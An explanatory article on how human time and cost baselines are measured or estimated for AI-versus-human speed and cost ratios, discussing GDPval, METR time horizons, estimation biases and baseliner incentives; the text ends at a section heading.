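# Measuring expert human time and cost in comparisons of AI and human work

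## The human side of a speed or cost ratio

A human baseline is the performance, time or cost of people on a task, measured or estimated for comparison with an AI system. Researchers and companies use human baselines to describe AI systems in hours of work and dollars, which most people understand. They often report the comparison as a ratio. A speed ratio divides the time a person needs for a task by the time an AI system needs for the same task, and a cost ratio does the same with costs. The AI figures come more or less directly from computer logs and a price list, but the human figures are much harder to get, and researchers have not agreed on a method.

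One such ratio reached the general press in September 2025, when OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 test tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. In its announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI said frontier models, the most capable at the time, were roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than industry experts. It added that these figures covered only the models' running time and the price of access, and left out human oversight, iteration and integration. Axios reported both the ratio and the caveat in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*.

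That caveat concerns the AI side. Neither text gives the source of the experts' hours, which is in an appendix to the research paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The experts reported how long each task takes, other professionals checked those reports, and the researchers multiplied the hours by the median US wage for the occupation. Across the 220 tasks they analysed, the average was 404 minutes and $361. The "100 times" figure therefore rests on working times that professionals reported themselves, not on measured times.

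### One invented task

Patwardhan and colleagues write H for the human and M for the model, with a subscript T for time and C for cost:

- speed ratio = H_T / M_T
- cost ratio = H_C / M_C, where H_C = hours × price per hour

Suppose an expert needs 6 hours for a task and costs $50 an hour, while an AI system needs 5 minutes and costs $1. The speed ratio is 360 minutes divided by 5, or 72. The cost ratio is $300 divided by $1, or 300. The table below keeps the AI figures fixed and changes only the human ones.

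| Human figures | Speed ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours at $50 | 72 | 300 |
| 3 hours at $50 | 36 | 150 |
| 12 hours at $50 | 144 | 600 |
| 6 hours at $100 | 72 | 600 |
| 12 hours at $100 | 144 | 1,200 |
| 4 hours at $75 | 48 | 300 |

The speed ratio is proportional to the human hours, and the cost ratio is proportional to both the hours and the hourly price. If the hours are 30% too high, both ratios are 30% too high. In the cost ratio, errors in the hours and the price multiply, which is how 300 becomes 1,200. Errors can also cancel, as in the last row, where a shorter time and a higher price give the original cost ratio. A plausible cost ratio is therefore weak evidence that either human input is right.

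The ratio also depends on the AI's time and cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) estimates that a newer and better model completed GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts and under 1% of the cost. If the human average was still 404 minutes, a ratio of 11 means the model took about 37 minutes per task, compared with about 4 minutes at a ratio of 100. OpenAI attributed its estimates only to "historical metrics", so a reader can't tell whether the human figure changed as well.

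### Where the hours and the dollars come from

Figures for human time and cost come from four kinds of source. Professionals report how long a task took them, or someone estimates it. Researchers recruit people, called baseliners, and time them doing the task. Clients on freelance marketplaces pay a known price for a finished job. Government statistics give the usual hourly wage in an occupation.

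A timed session gives the hours but not their price, an official wage gives an hourly price but not the hours, and a freelance payment gives the total cost but may leave the hours unknown. Calculating a cost ratio often requires combining two of these sources, so the ratio is subject to the errors of both.

The cost and speed ratios in *Parthenon Law* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for legal work, rely heavily on estimates. The researchers assigned 3, 10 or 20 hours to each of 1,251 legal matters according to its complexity, without having lawyers work through them under controlled conditions. This gave a blended figure of 12.6 hours per matter, which they priced at $349 an hour, a rate from the legal-software company Clio. The resulting cost was $4,399 per matter, against $0.81 for the AI system, a ratio of about 5,400. They also estimated the agent's running time, which they hadn't logged,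 so both times in their speed ratio of around 70 are estimates. In *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, engineers reported spending 8 to 160 working hours per task, while an agent run averaged 9 minutes. Using that average, the speed ratio ranges from about 50 to more than 1,000, depending on the task.

Timed sessions cost more to run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has one of the larger collections of them. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. The paper also describes SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on prices, which uses about 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork with real payouts totalling over $1 million.

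Whatever the source, a researcher must decide who the person is, what counts as good enough work, when the clock starts and stops, what to do with failed attempts, and which price to use.

The choice of person can affect the ratio more than anything else. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a small set of issues from METR's own software projects. Both groups could do the job, but the maintainers already knew the code. If the 6 hours in the invented task had come from contractors like these, using a maintainer's time instead would lower the speed ratio from 72 to somewhere between 4 and 14.

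Differences in quality can bias the ratio in either direction. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports a study in which the company Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks. Most of their attempts took 30 to 180 minutes, while the AI model Claude Opus 5 finished all of its attempts in under 10. But the accountants' average score was about 37%, and the model scored 100%. A ratio of those raw times understates the model's advantage, because much of the human time went into wrong answers. In *Buildrix*, every engineer succeeded but only 79% of agent runs did, so a ratio of raw times would overstate the agents' advantage.

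A speed ratio depends on which parts of the work are timed and in what units. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an AI agent that sorts patients' remote readings by urgency, clinicians took a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading, depending on the clinician. They worked from a summary that someone had already prepared, whereas the agent had to collect the same kind of information itself through 21 software tools, so the researchers warned against comparing the two durations directly. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compares an estimated 385 hours of human labour with 20 hours of computing, a ratio of 19.3. It also gives a ratio of 58, from 48.1 eight-hour workdays against 0.83 calendar days. The second ratio is three times the first because a calendar day has 24 hours and a workday has 8. Counting the reviewers'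 weekends would raise the second ratio to about 81.

Failed attempts are easy to overlook because the final number often doesn't reflect them. On their longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded, and they computed human times from the successes. If a person gives up after five hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, so dropping the attempt tends to make the task look shorter than it is. However, there is a reason to drop failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the limits of this work.

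The $349 in the legal example is the hourly rate a client pays, which also has to cover the firm's overhead, unbilled time and profit. At that rate, the 6 hours of the invented task would cost $2,094 instead of $300. A median wage, by contrast, is too low when the experts are unusually senior. The GDPval experts had 14 years of experience on average, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their wage figures probably understate what such people cost.

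Readers of a published ratio can't know any of this unless the researchers report it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, how the researchers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the AI one. Studies of speed and cost could report the same details.

### Ratios, time horizons and dollar values

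Human baselines have uses besides ratios. METR uses human times to compute an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. Benchmark builders also assign each task a dollar value so they can report how much a set of tasks is worth. An error in the human times affects each use differently.

An error in the human figure changes a ratio by the same factor, as in the table. It changes a time horizon by the same factor too, but most people care about the trend in horizons, which is much less sensitive to such errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Suppose that every human time in their data was twice too long. Every model's horizon would then be twice too long, but the doubling time wouldn't change, because the common factor cancels when one horizon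 is compared with another. The trend would, however, reach any given length, say a month of work, one doubling later, or about seven months. A tenfold error would delay that date by 3.3 doublings, a little under two years. Using only models from 2024, the same paper gives a shorter doubling time of 143 days, and at that pace a tenfold error would mean a delay of about 16 months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this on METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

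All this assumes that the error is about the same for short and long tasks. If researchers overestimate long tasks more than short ones, newer models get too much credit and the trend looks too steep. This is a real concern because each of the roughly 230 tasks in the suite METR (2026) described in March has either an observed or an estimated human length, and most of the longer tasks had no timed attempts, according to METR's January note. ErnestScribbler raises a related problem, that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, but lacked the data to test it.

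A time horizon is also not a speed ratio, though people sometimes read it as one. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, which is the amount of human labour the model can replace with a 50% success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time, but its exact time can't be worked out from the horizon.

Errors in dollar values have different effects, because these values aren't divided by an AI figure. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each GDPval task at its estimated hours times the median wage, for an average of $391. If every value is 50% too high, the total is too, but the share of it that a model can earn stays the same. Uneven errors do more harm because the values are so skewed. Half the tasks are worth less than about $147, while the most valuable is worth $32,029, or about 6% of the total for all 1,320. One professional's bad guess about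 that task would shift the total more than dozens of bad guesses about ordinary tasks. Dollar value is also a poor stand-in for difficulty. A METR note reports that the price of a SWE-Lancer job doesn't correlate with how often a model succeeds at it, and says the reason is unclear.

### Replacing a person and assisting one

The ratios so far compare an unaided person with an AI system working alone. That comparison suits someone considering handing over the whole task. It requires measuring the person's full time, from receiving the request to delivering something usable.

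An employer who plans to keep the expert and supply the tool also needs to know how long the same expert takes with the tool, including the time to write instructions, wait, and check and repair the output. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), an underwriter took about 120 minutes per case by hand and about 30 with an AI agent, including 5 to 10 minutes of human review, which is a speed ratio of 4. The paper's estimate of $60 to $75 in saved labour per case implies pay of $40 to $50 an hour. Dividing two hours of that pay by the AI system's cost of $0.55 would give a cost ratio of roughly 145 to 180. Adding pay for the 30 minutes of assisted time to the AI cost lowers the ratio to just under 4.

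In the invented task, suppose the expert spends 90 minutes checking the AI output, and 4 outputs in 10 are so poor that the expert has to redo the task from scratch. The average time with the tool is then 5 + 90 + 0.4 × 360 = 239 minutes, and the speed ratio falls from 72 to 1.5. (Patwardhan and colleagues use a similar formula, and GPT-5's speed advantage over the experts falls from 90 times to 1.12 times.) Now suppose the 6-hour estimate is wrong and the task really takes 12 hours. The simple ratio doubles to 144, but the assisted ratio rises only from 1.5 to 1.9, because each redo also takes longer. In this setting, the checking time and the failure rate should be measured at least as carefully as the unaided hours.

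Even a carefully timed AI-assisted session can give a misleading speed ratio if nobody checks the output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same model to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it and finishes in 6. The first is 2.6 times faster than working by hand and the second 15 times faster, but the second brief still contains both errors, which someone will have to deal with later. Lijo therefore wants studies to report time saved together with the change in the rate of defects that get through.

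The two comparisons are also getting harder to separate, because many professionals now routinely use AI tools. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can build AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. A baseline like this reflects how people actually work, but it compares an AI system with a person who has AI help. The resulting speed ratio would probably be smaller than if the same person had worked alone.

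## Task durations that experts report or models estimate

The cheapest way to find out how long a task takes a human is to ask for an estimate. Researchers can ask the person who did the work or someone who has only read a description of it, and increasingly they ask a language model. They rely on estimates most for long tasks, which cost the most to time. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated times, which are noisier.

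### How GDPval collected its hours

Each GDPval task began with something a professional had produced at work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The professional wrote a request that would lead to that product, added any reference files, and reported how long the task takes in the real world.

Reviewers then checked the whole submission, including the time. An OpenAI model first screened it for problems, such as a task that looked simple enough to finish in five minutes. A generalist then checked it against the project's requirements, and someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was typical of the job and whether a colleague could do it with the material provided. A third expert sent comments back to the author until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. Experts in the occupation also rated each task's difficulty, quality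 and time to complete, and several independently checked the time the author gave and corrected errors.

The procedure did not require reviewers to do the task themselves. Without doing it, a reviewer can catch a typing error or an absurd number, but can hardly tell whether a financial model took five hours or seven. Most reviewers also came from the same pool of experts who wrote the tasks, so they may share the writers' assumptions about how long work takes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "it is possible that experts under-estimated or over-estimated time taken".

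The table shows the resulting hours for the full set and for the gold subset, the 220 tasks that OpenAI published and had human experts grade.

| Hours to complete | Gold subset (220 tasks) | Full set (1,320 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25th percentile | 2.38 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 4 |
| Mean | 9.49 | 8.63 |
| 75th percentile | 10 | 8 |
| Maximum | 100 | 605 |

In both sets the mean is about twice the median, because a few very long tasks pull it up. The longest task, at 605 hours, or about 15 forty-hour weeks, makes up about 5% of all the hours in the full set. An expert probably couldn't remember the working time on a project of that length with much precision. The round quartiles in the full set (2, 4 and 8 hours) suggest that many experts were thinking in quarter-days, half-days and days.

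The speed ratio uses an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the same 220 tasks instead of 9.49 hours, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't explain the difference. With 9.49 hours, the naive ratio for GPT-5, which ignores quality and review, would be about 127 instead of 90.

The dollar values make the gap harder to explain. The average gold task is valued at $398 in the table that gives 9.49 hours and at $361 in the ratio analysis. The extra 2.8 hours add only $37, or less than $14 an hour, which is far below normal pay for such professional work. Longer times for the same tasks at the same wages can't account for this. Either some tasks are shorter in the 9.49-hour data while others are much longer, or the two averages come from different versions of the data. Using the table's figures would raise the speed ratio by 41% but the cost ratio by only about 10%.

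There is some evidence that the reported hours track how demanding the tasks are. Models did best against the experts on tasks reported to take up to two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as the reported time rose. This supports the order of the tasks but not the number of hours, because the pattern would look the same if every expert had reported twice the true time.

The hours may also include work that the written task leaves out. A GDPval prompt provides the full context, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that working out the context often takes effort in a real job. If experts counted that effort in their real-world times, the comparison includes human time for work that the model doesn't have to do.

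### Remembering a task and forecasting one

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect a task to take less time than it does, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students to predict when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average but took about 56, or 64% longer. Fewer than half finished by the date they had given for a worst case.

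This evidence doesn't justify adding 64% to GDPval's hours, mainly because the students were forecasting, while the GDPval experts were mostly looking back at a kind of work they had already done. The students were also predicting a completion date, and a thesis can be late because its author spent a week on something else, so lateness is a poor guide to active time, the time spent working on the task.

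Research on software projects often measures effort in working hours. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that effort overran by 30–40% on average. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), which reviewed studies of many kinds of work, found that people tend to overestimate the time for small tasks and underestimate it for large ones.

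We should expect part of this pattern from any sensible person with incomplete information. Someone who is unsure how long a task will take does well to guess closer to a typical length, so the guesses vary less than the true times. Such guesses can be right on average and still be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, argue that people consult past experience when they forecast how long a task will take, but underestimate because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. This memory bias would make the human times in GDPval too short and the published speed ratio too low. They give no single percentage correction because the size of the error varies with the task and the setting.

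Studies of working hours suggest the opposite. Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited*, compared people's estimates of their weekly hours with time diaries, in which people go through a day activity by activity and researchers add up the time spent on work. The estimates were about 5–10% higher on average, and the gap was larger among people who reported very long weeks. Some of the gap may come from comparing different weeks. Frazis and Stewart (2004), in *What Can Time-Use Data Tell Us About Hours of Work?*, found that the hours in the main US labour survey were close to diary hours when both covered the same weeks.

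These findings don't contradict each other, since a working week is not a task. But they leave it unclear whether GDPval's hours are too high or too low. The size of the error is easier to bound roughly. If the experts overstated their hours by 10%, GPT-5's naive ratio of 90 should be 82. If they were as optimistic about past work as software teams are about future work, and the true times were 35% longer, the ratio should be about 122. Errors of this size matter, but they are too small to account for a ratio of 90. The errors on individual tasks could be much larger than the average error.

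GDPval's reviewers may have reduced the error by correcting authors' optimism, since Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not those of others. But an author's estimate could have anchored a reviewer who saw it before judging the task's duration. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's (2004) experiment, *The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates*, found that software professionals gave estimates close to what the client expected, even when they knew that the client had no basis for the expectation.

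### What developers believed about their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports a 2025 METR trial that tested a different kind of estimate, how much time people think an AI tool saves them. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real issues to work on in those projects, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

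The researchers then randomly assigned each issue to a condition that either allowed AI tools or prohibited generative AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tools they liked, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each issue took.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had reduced their time by 20%. But issues took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval, 2% to 39%). Outside experts in economics had forecast a reduction of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

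By these numbers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with AI according to the forecast, 80 according to the later belief and 119 according to the measurement. The corresponding speedups, calculated as time without AI divided by time with AI, are 1.32, 1.25 and 0.84. So after weeks of experience, the developers overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5 and believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

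The trial shows that developers misjudged how much time AI had saved them, not that self-reported times are worthless, as is sometimes claimed. The measured times were themselves self-reports, which developers made for each issue soon after finishing it, with a screen recording that researchers could check. Each developer did each issue only once, either with AI or without, so to estimate the time saved they had to imagine how long the issue would have taken the other way. That is harder than estimating how long a familiar kind of work takes, as GDPval's experts did. Employees have to make the same harder estimate when a survey asks how many hours AI saved them last week.

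Individual issues with longer forecasts tended to take longer, and the researchers used the forecasts to reduce noise in their analysis. As in GDPval, people could rank tasks by length more accurately than they could estimate how long each would take.

The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025. METR reported in February 2026 that a later round of the experiment pointed towards a speedup. By then many developers were unwilling to do some of their work without AI, which made the size of the speedup hard to measure. The gap between belief and measurement in the first trial is still the best direct evidence of how wrong such beliefs can be.

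### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate human time for more tasks than people can. In November 2025, Anthropic had Claude do this for 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, as Tamkin and McCrory describe in *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations*. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional with the right skills, tools and background information would need to do the task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude's help.

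Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI and that AI reduced the time by about 80%, a speed ratio of 5. The ratio was much higher for some kinds of work. For example, Claude estimated that developing a school curriculum would take 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, a ratio of about 25.

Both times in these ratios are estimates, and the time with Claude covers only work that appears in the conversation. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that this leaves out time a user spends correcting the result afterward. If a task takes 1.4 hours (84 minutes) without AI, an 80% reduction leaves about 17 minutes, and another 30 minutes of corrections would lower the ratio from 5 to 1.8.

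They tested the estimates in two ways. First, they varied the wording of the prompt. The answers agreed closely, which shows that Claude is consistent but not that it is accurate. The second, more informative test used tickets from software projects, which are short descriptions of work to do. Developers had recorded an initial estimate for each ticket and the time they eventually logged, and Claude made its own estimate from the ticket's text. The rank correlation with the logged times, which would be 1 if the estimates put the tickets in the same order as the logged times, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers.

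Claude was almost as good as the developers at ordering the tickets, although it had less information about the projects. Neither ordered them very well, but logged times contain errors, so even a perfect estimator would fall short of 1. The test covers only software, so it offers little reassurance about Claude's estimates for legal or medical work.

In the same test, Claude's estimates were too long for short tickets and too short for long ones. Suppose a model is right about two-hour tasks, but its estimates grow only with the square root of the true time. It would estimate 42 minutes for a 15-minute task and 8 hours for a 32-hour task. The speed ratio would be 2.8 times its true value for the short task and a quarter of its true value for the long one. An average over many tasks could be too high or too low, depending on the mix of short and long tasks.

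The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* used Claude to estimate human times and to judge whether Claude had completed each task successfully. On the fitted trend, Claude's success rate fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours of human time for tasks submitted through Anthropic's API, and at about 19 hours for conversations on Claude.ai. These figures resemble METR's time horizons, but users chose the tasks, and on Claude.ai they could steer the model at every step. Claude also made both judgments, so if it misunderstands what a task requires, it may underestimate the time and wrongly count the result as a success.

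Anthropic also tracks how much of its own AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The index weights each task by human working time and partly relies on ratings by Claude. If those ratings include the durations, compression could distort the share. For example, if Claude leads ten one-hour tasks and a person leads one 40-hour task, Claude's share is 20%. If the long task is instead estimated at 10 hours, the share rises to 50%.

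### Estimates that experts correct

One remedy is to have experts correct a model's first estimate. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, did this for a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies. The tasks include screening job applicants, writing investment reports and building mobile apps. The corrected estimates total 2,420 professional hours and are the basis for the benchmark's dollar value.

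That is an average of about 26 hours per task. The best-scoring system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, took 14 minutes on average, a speed ratio of about 110. This is a naive ratio in GDPval's sense. The system scored only 64 out of 100, so much of its output fell short of what the companies wanted.

How far the corrected hours can be trusted depends on how the experts worked. An expert who has done a task many times can correct a bad estimate, but one who sees "20 hours" and has no strong opinion will probably leave it near 20, like the software professionals who stayed close to the client's number. A safer procedure would be to have some experts give their own estimates before they see the model's. If these differ from the model's estimates much more than the corrected ones do, anchoring is a likely reason.

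### OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks

Some widely reported claims about AI progress now use task durations of uncertain origin. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The bands are based on estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Nobody timed researchers on these tasks to get the labels. OpenAI had used similar bands two months earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), where an AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, using the estimated time a human would take as a proxy. The September post doesn't say whether people or a model made those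 estimates. A model seems more likely, since an AI system was already going through the sessions and there must have been many of them, but this is a guess.

A constant bias in the duration labels would do little harm to the finding that the success rate rose from 23% to 46%, just as it does little harm to the trend in time horizons. The rate would still have doubled, but on tasks shorter or longer than the labels indicate. A change in the labels between March and October would be more serious. If a newer model had produced the October labels and tended to give higher estimates, easier tasks would have moved up into each band and raised its success rate without any real progress. Relabelling a sample of the March tasks with the October method would show whether this happened.

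The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers were also delegating a different mix of work by October. Better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement, because two tasks with the same time label can differ a lot in how well they suit an agent.

Labels like these are easy to misread. OpenAI's September post said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Like a time horizon, the label refers to a person's time, and the agents may have needed less or more. Fortune (2026) instead described these as tasks that took the agents between four and eight hours, which would mean the agents were about as slow as people.

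### Inferring human time from model failures

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) infers how long tasks take people based on which AI models solve which tasks, rather than asking people or models for estimates as the methods above do. The idea is that tasks only the best models can solve probably take people a long time.

They use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring educational tests. Each model *j* has an ability θ<sub>j</sub>, and each task *i* has a difficulty b<sub>i</sub> and a discrimination a<sub>i</sub>, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that the model solves the task is

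P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>j</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)</sup>)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The researchers fit all these numbers at once to a table of successes and failures on several benchmarks. The fit alone gives difficulties on a scale with no units. To convert them into time, Liu and colleagues took 170 tasks for which METR had published human times, h, and fitted a straight line:

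log h<sub>i</sub> = slope × b<sub>i</sub> + intercept

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. A task three units harder than a 10-minute task should therefore take a person a little under two hours. To estimate human times for any new benchmark, the researchers only need to run models on it and read the times off the line.

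BRIDGE was also tested on two other benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real software issues in four time categories, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. BRIDGE's typical times rose from each category to the next and matched the categories better than direct estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Those two models showed the same compression as Claude and separated the longer categories poorly, even though the prompts gave them the full task description and examples of known durations. However, the categories are themselves human estimates, so this test does not compare BRIDGE with measured times.

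The second benchmark, Cybench, records how long the first people to solve each security challenge in a competition took. About 92% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The two language models got the order roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. This is a good result for BRIDGE, but the first people to solve a challenge in a competition are faster than a typical professional. The researchers also left out every challenge that no model had solved, because the method can't reliably estimate times for such tasks, which makes it least useful for the tasks that current AI finds hardest.

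BRIDGE also doesn't need a complete table of results. After the researchers deleted half of the recorded successes and failures, its difficulty estimates still had a correlation of over 0.97 with the originals. This check doesn't test whether difficulty for models is the same thing as time for people.

That assumption makes the inferred times unreliable for comparing models with people. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours because it involves reading thousands of pages, but nearly every model can do it. BRIDGE would rate the task as easy and might estimate a human time of 10 minutes. If a model takes 5 minutes, the estimated speed ratio would be 2, when the true ratio is 96. Conversely, BRIDGE would estimate a human time of hours for a visual puzzle that a person solves in a minute but most models fail. Because the method infers human times from model results, it hides the differences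 between human and machine abilities that a speed ratio should show.

A similar problem affects trends. BRIDGE finds that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months, which Liu and colleagues present as independent support for METR's figure of about seven months. BRIDGE does provide some independent support, because its data include benchmarks that METR didn't use. But it uses METR's human times to convert its results into hours, and its argument for expecting a straight line also starts from METR's finding that the horizon grows exponentially.

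The inferred times can also shift as AI improves. If developers train new models heavily on one kind of task, and even weak models start to solve it, a new fit will make that kind of task look easier and so shorter for people, even though people still take as long as before. This makes BRIDGE more useful for sorting the tasks in a large benchmark by rough length than for supplying the numerator of a speed ratio. The ratio needs times from people for at least some of the tasks, preferably including those on which models do unusually well or badly.

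## Timing people while they do the task

In a timed session, a person attempts the task while researchers record the working time, so nobody has to remember or guess it. The recorded time still depends on what the researchers pay for, when they stop timing and how well the person knows the tools.

### How METR timed its baseliners

Kwa and colleagues took their tasks from three collections, and METR timed people differently on each. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take people from one minute to 30 hours. METR recruited professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

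Baseliners received written instructions, typically between a sentence and a few paragraphs long, and any code, data or documents the task needed. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, on an open-source platform called Vivaria, and tried to reach a target score calculated by a program. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It paid for up to eight hours per task, with a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. (The paper's total of 558 attempts on longer tasks also includes RE-Bench.) For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had to rely on estimates.

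RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Problems like this have no natural end, so METR gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. METR set the length of every task at eight hours. An AI model passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores and made the pass mark harder for models to reach.

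The third collection, SWAA, has 66 small tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR's own employees did them in a custom web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. The usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, and on a two-second question, ten extra seconds would make the measured time six times the true one.

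By 2025, METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselining, plus further sums on infrastructure and payments to task writers. Thomas Kwa gave this figure in a reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), a pseudonymous critique on the forum LessWrong. If the money paid for the 2,529 hours in METR's long-tasks paper, it comes to about $60 an hour, or more than $500 for each successful attempt on a longer task. Kwa added that because good tasks are so expensive, METR made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

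### What the pay rewards

Anyone paid only by the hour has a reason to work slowly. METR's bonuses counteract this, but they also give people a reason to quit.

Suppose a baseliner earns the same hourly pay on every task, plus $200 for each success. Three hours into a hard task, they think they have a 25% chance of finishing within the five paid hours that remain. Staying would earn them an expected bonus of $50. If they could instead spend those five hours on two easier tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, their expected bonus would be $320, so a sensible baseliner would switch.

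Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early when they expected to earn more elsewhere. They calculated the contractors' time horizon using the same method as for AI models and got about 1.5 hours. They would have expected close to eight, since they paid for up to eight hours per task. They attribute the low figure largely to the incentives, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily outperform skilled professionals.

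Quitting also shortens the average recorded time, because abandoned attempts drop out of the data and the people who finish are more likely to be those who were making quick progress. Abandoned attempts are called censored because they give only a minimum time. The speed bonus shortens the times too, since few people compete with their colleagues on speed in ordinary work. The target score limits how much quality a baseliner can sacrifice for speed, but only for the aspects of quality that the scoring program checks.

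The eight-hour limit has a similar effect, which abstractapplic illustrates with two imaginary tasks. One takes people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. If sessions stop at eight hours, successful attempts average 4.5 hours on both tasks, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. An AI system that needs 30 minutes would appear 9 times as fast as people on both tasks, when it is actually 11 times as fast on the first and 101 times as fast on the second. A published human time is much easier to interpret alongside the success rate, which here would be 78% for the shorter task and only 7% for the longer one.

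When METR had no successful timed session, the incentive could instead favor reporting longer times. Nobody completed abstractapplic's task in a timed session, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester, someone who tries out a task before its release. Abstractapplic, who contributed the task, had to recruit the playtester, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. Abstractapplic says both were honest but is uneasy about the arrangement. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one of those numbers is probably wrong.

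Together, these biases could make the trend in time horizons look too steep, because times are probably too short for the timed tasks, which tend to be easier, and may be too long for the estimated tasks, which tend to be harder. But when abstractapplic removed the estimated tasks from the data, the trend hardly changed, and it still had AI systems completing month-long tasks before 2030. One possible reason is that METR's estimates were good, and another is that the models of the time failed nearly all the estimated tasks, so the estimated lengths had little effect on the trend. If the second reason is right, errors in the estimates could matter more now, because newer models succeed at much longer tasks.

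Megan Kinniment of METR replied that its researchers were most confident that the trend was exponential, less confident in the precise doubling time, and least confident in the exact horizons. Like speed ratios, the horizons depend on the absolute human times.

### Freelancers and office workers

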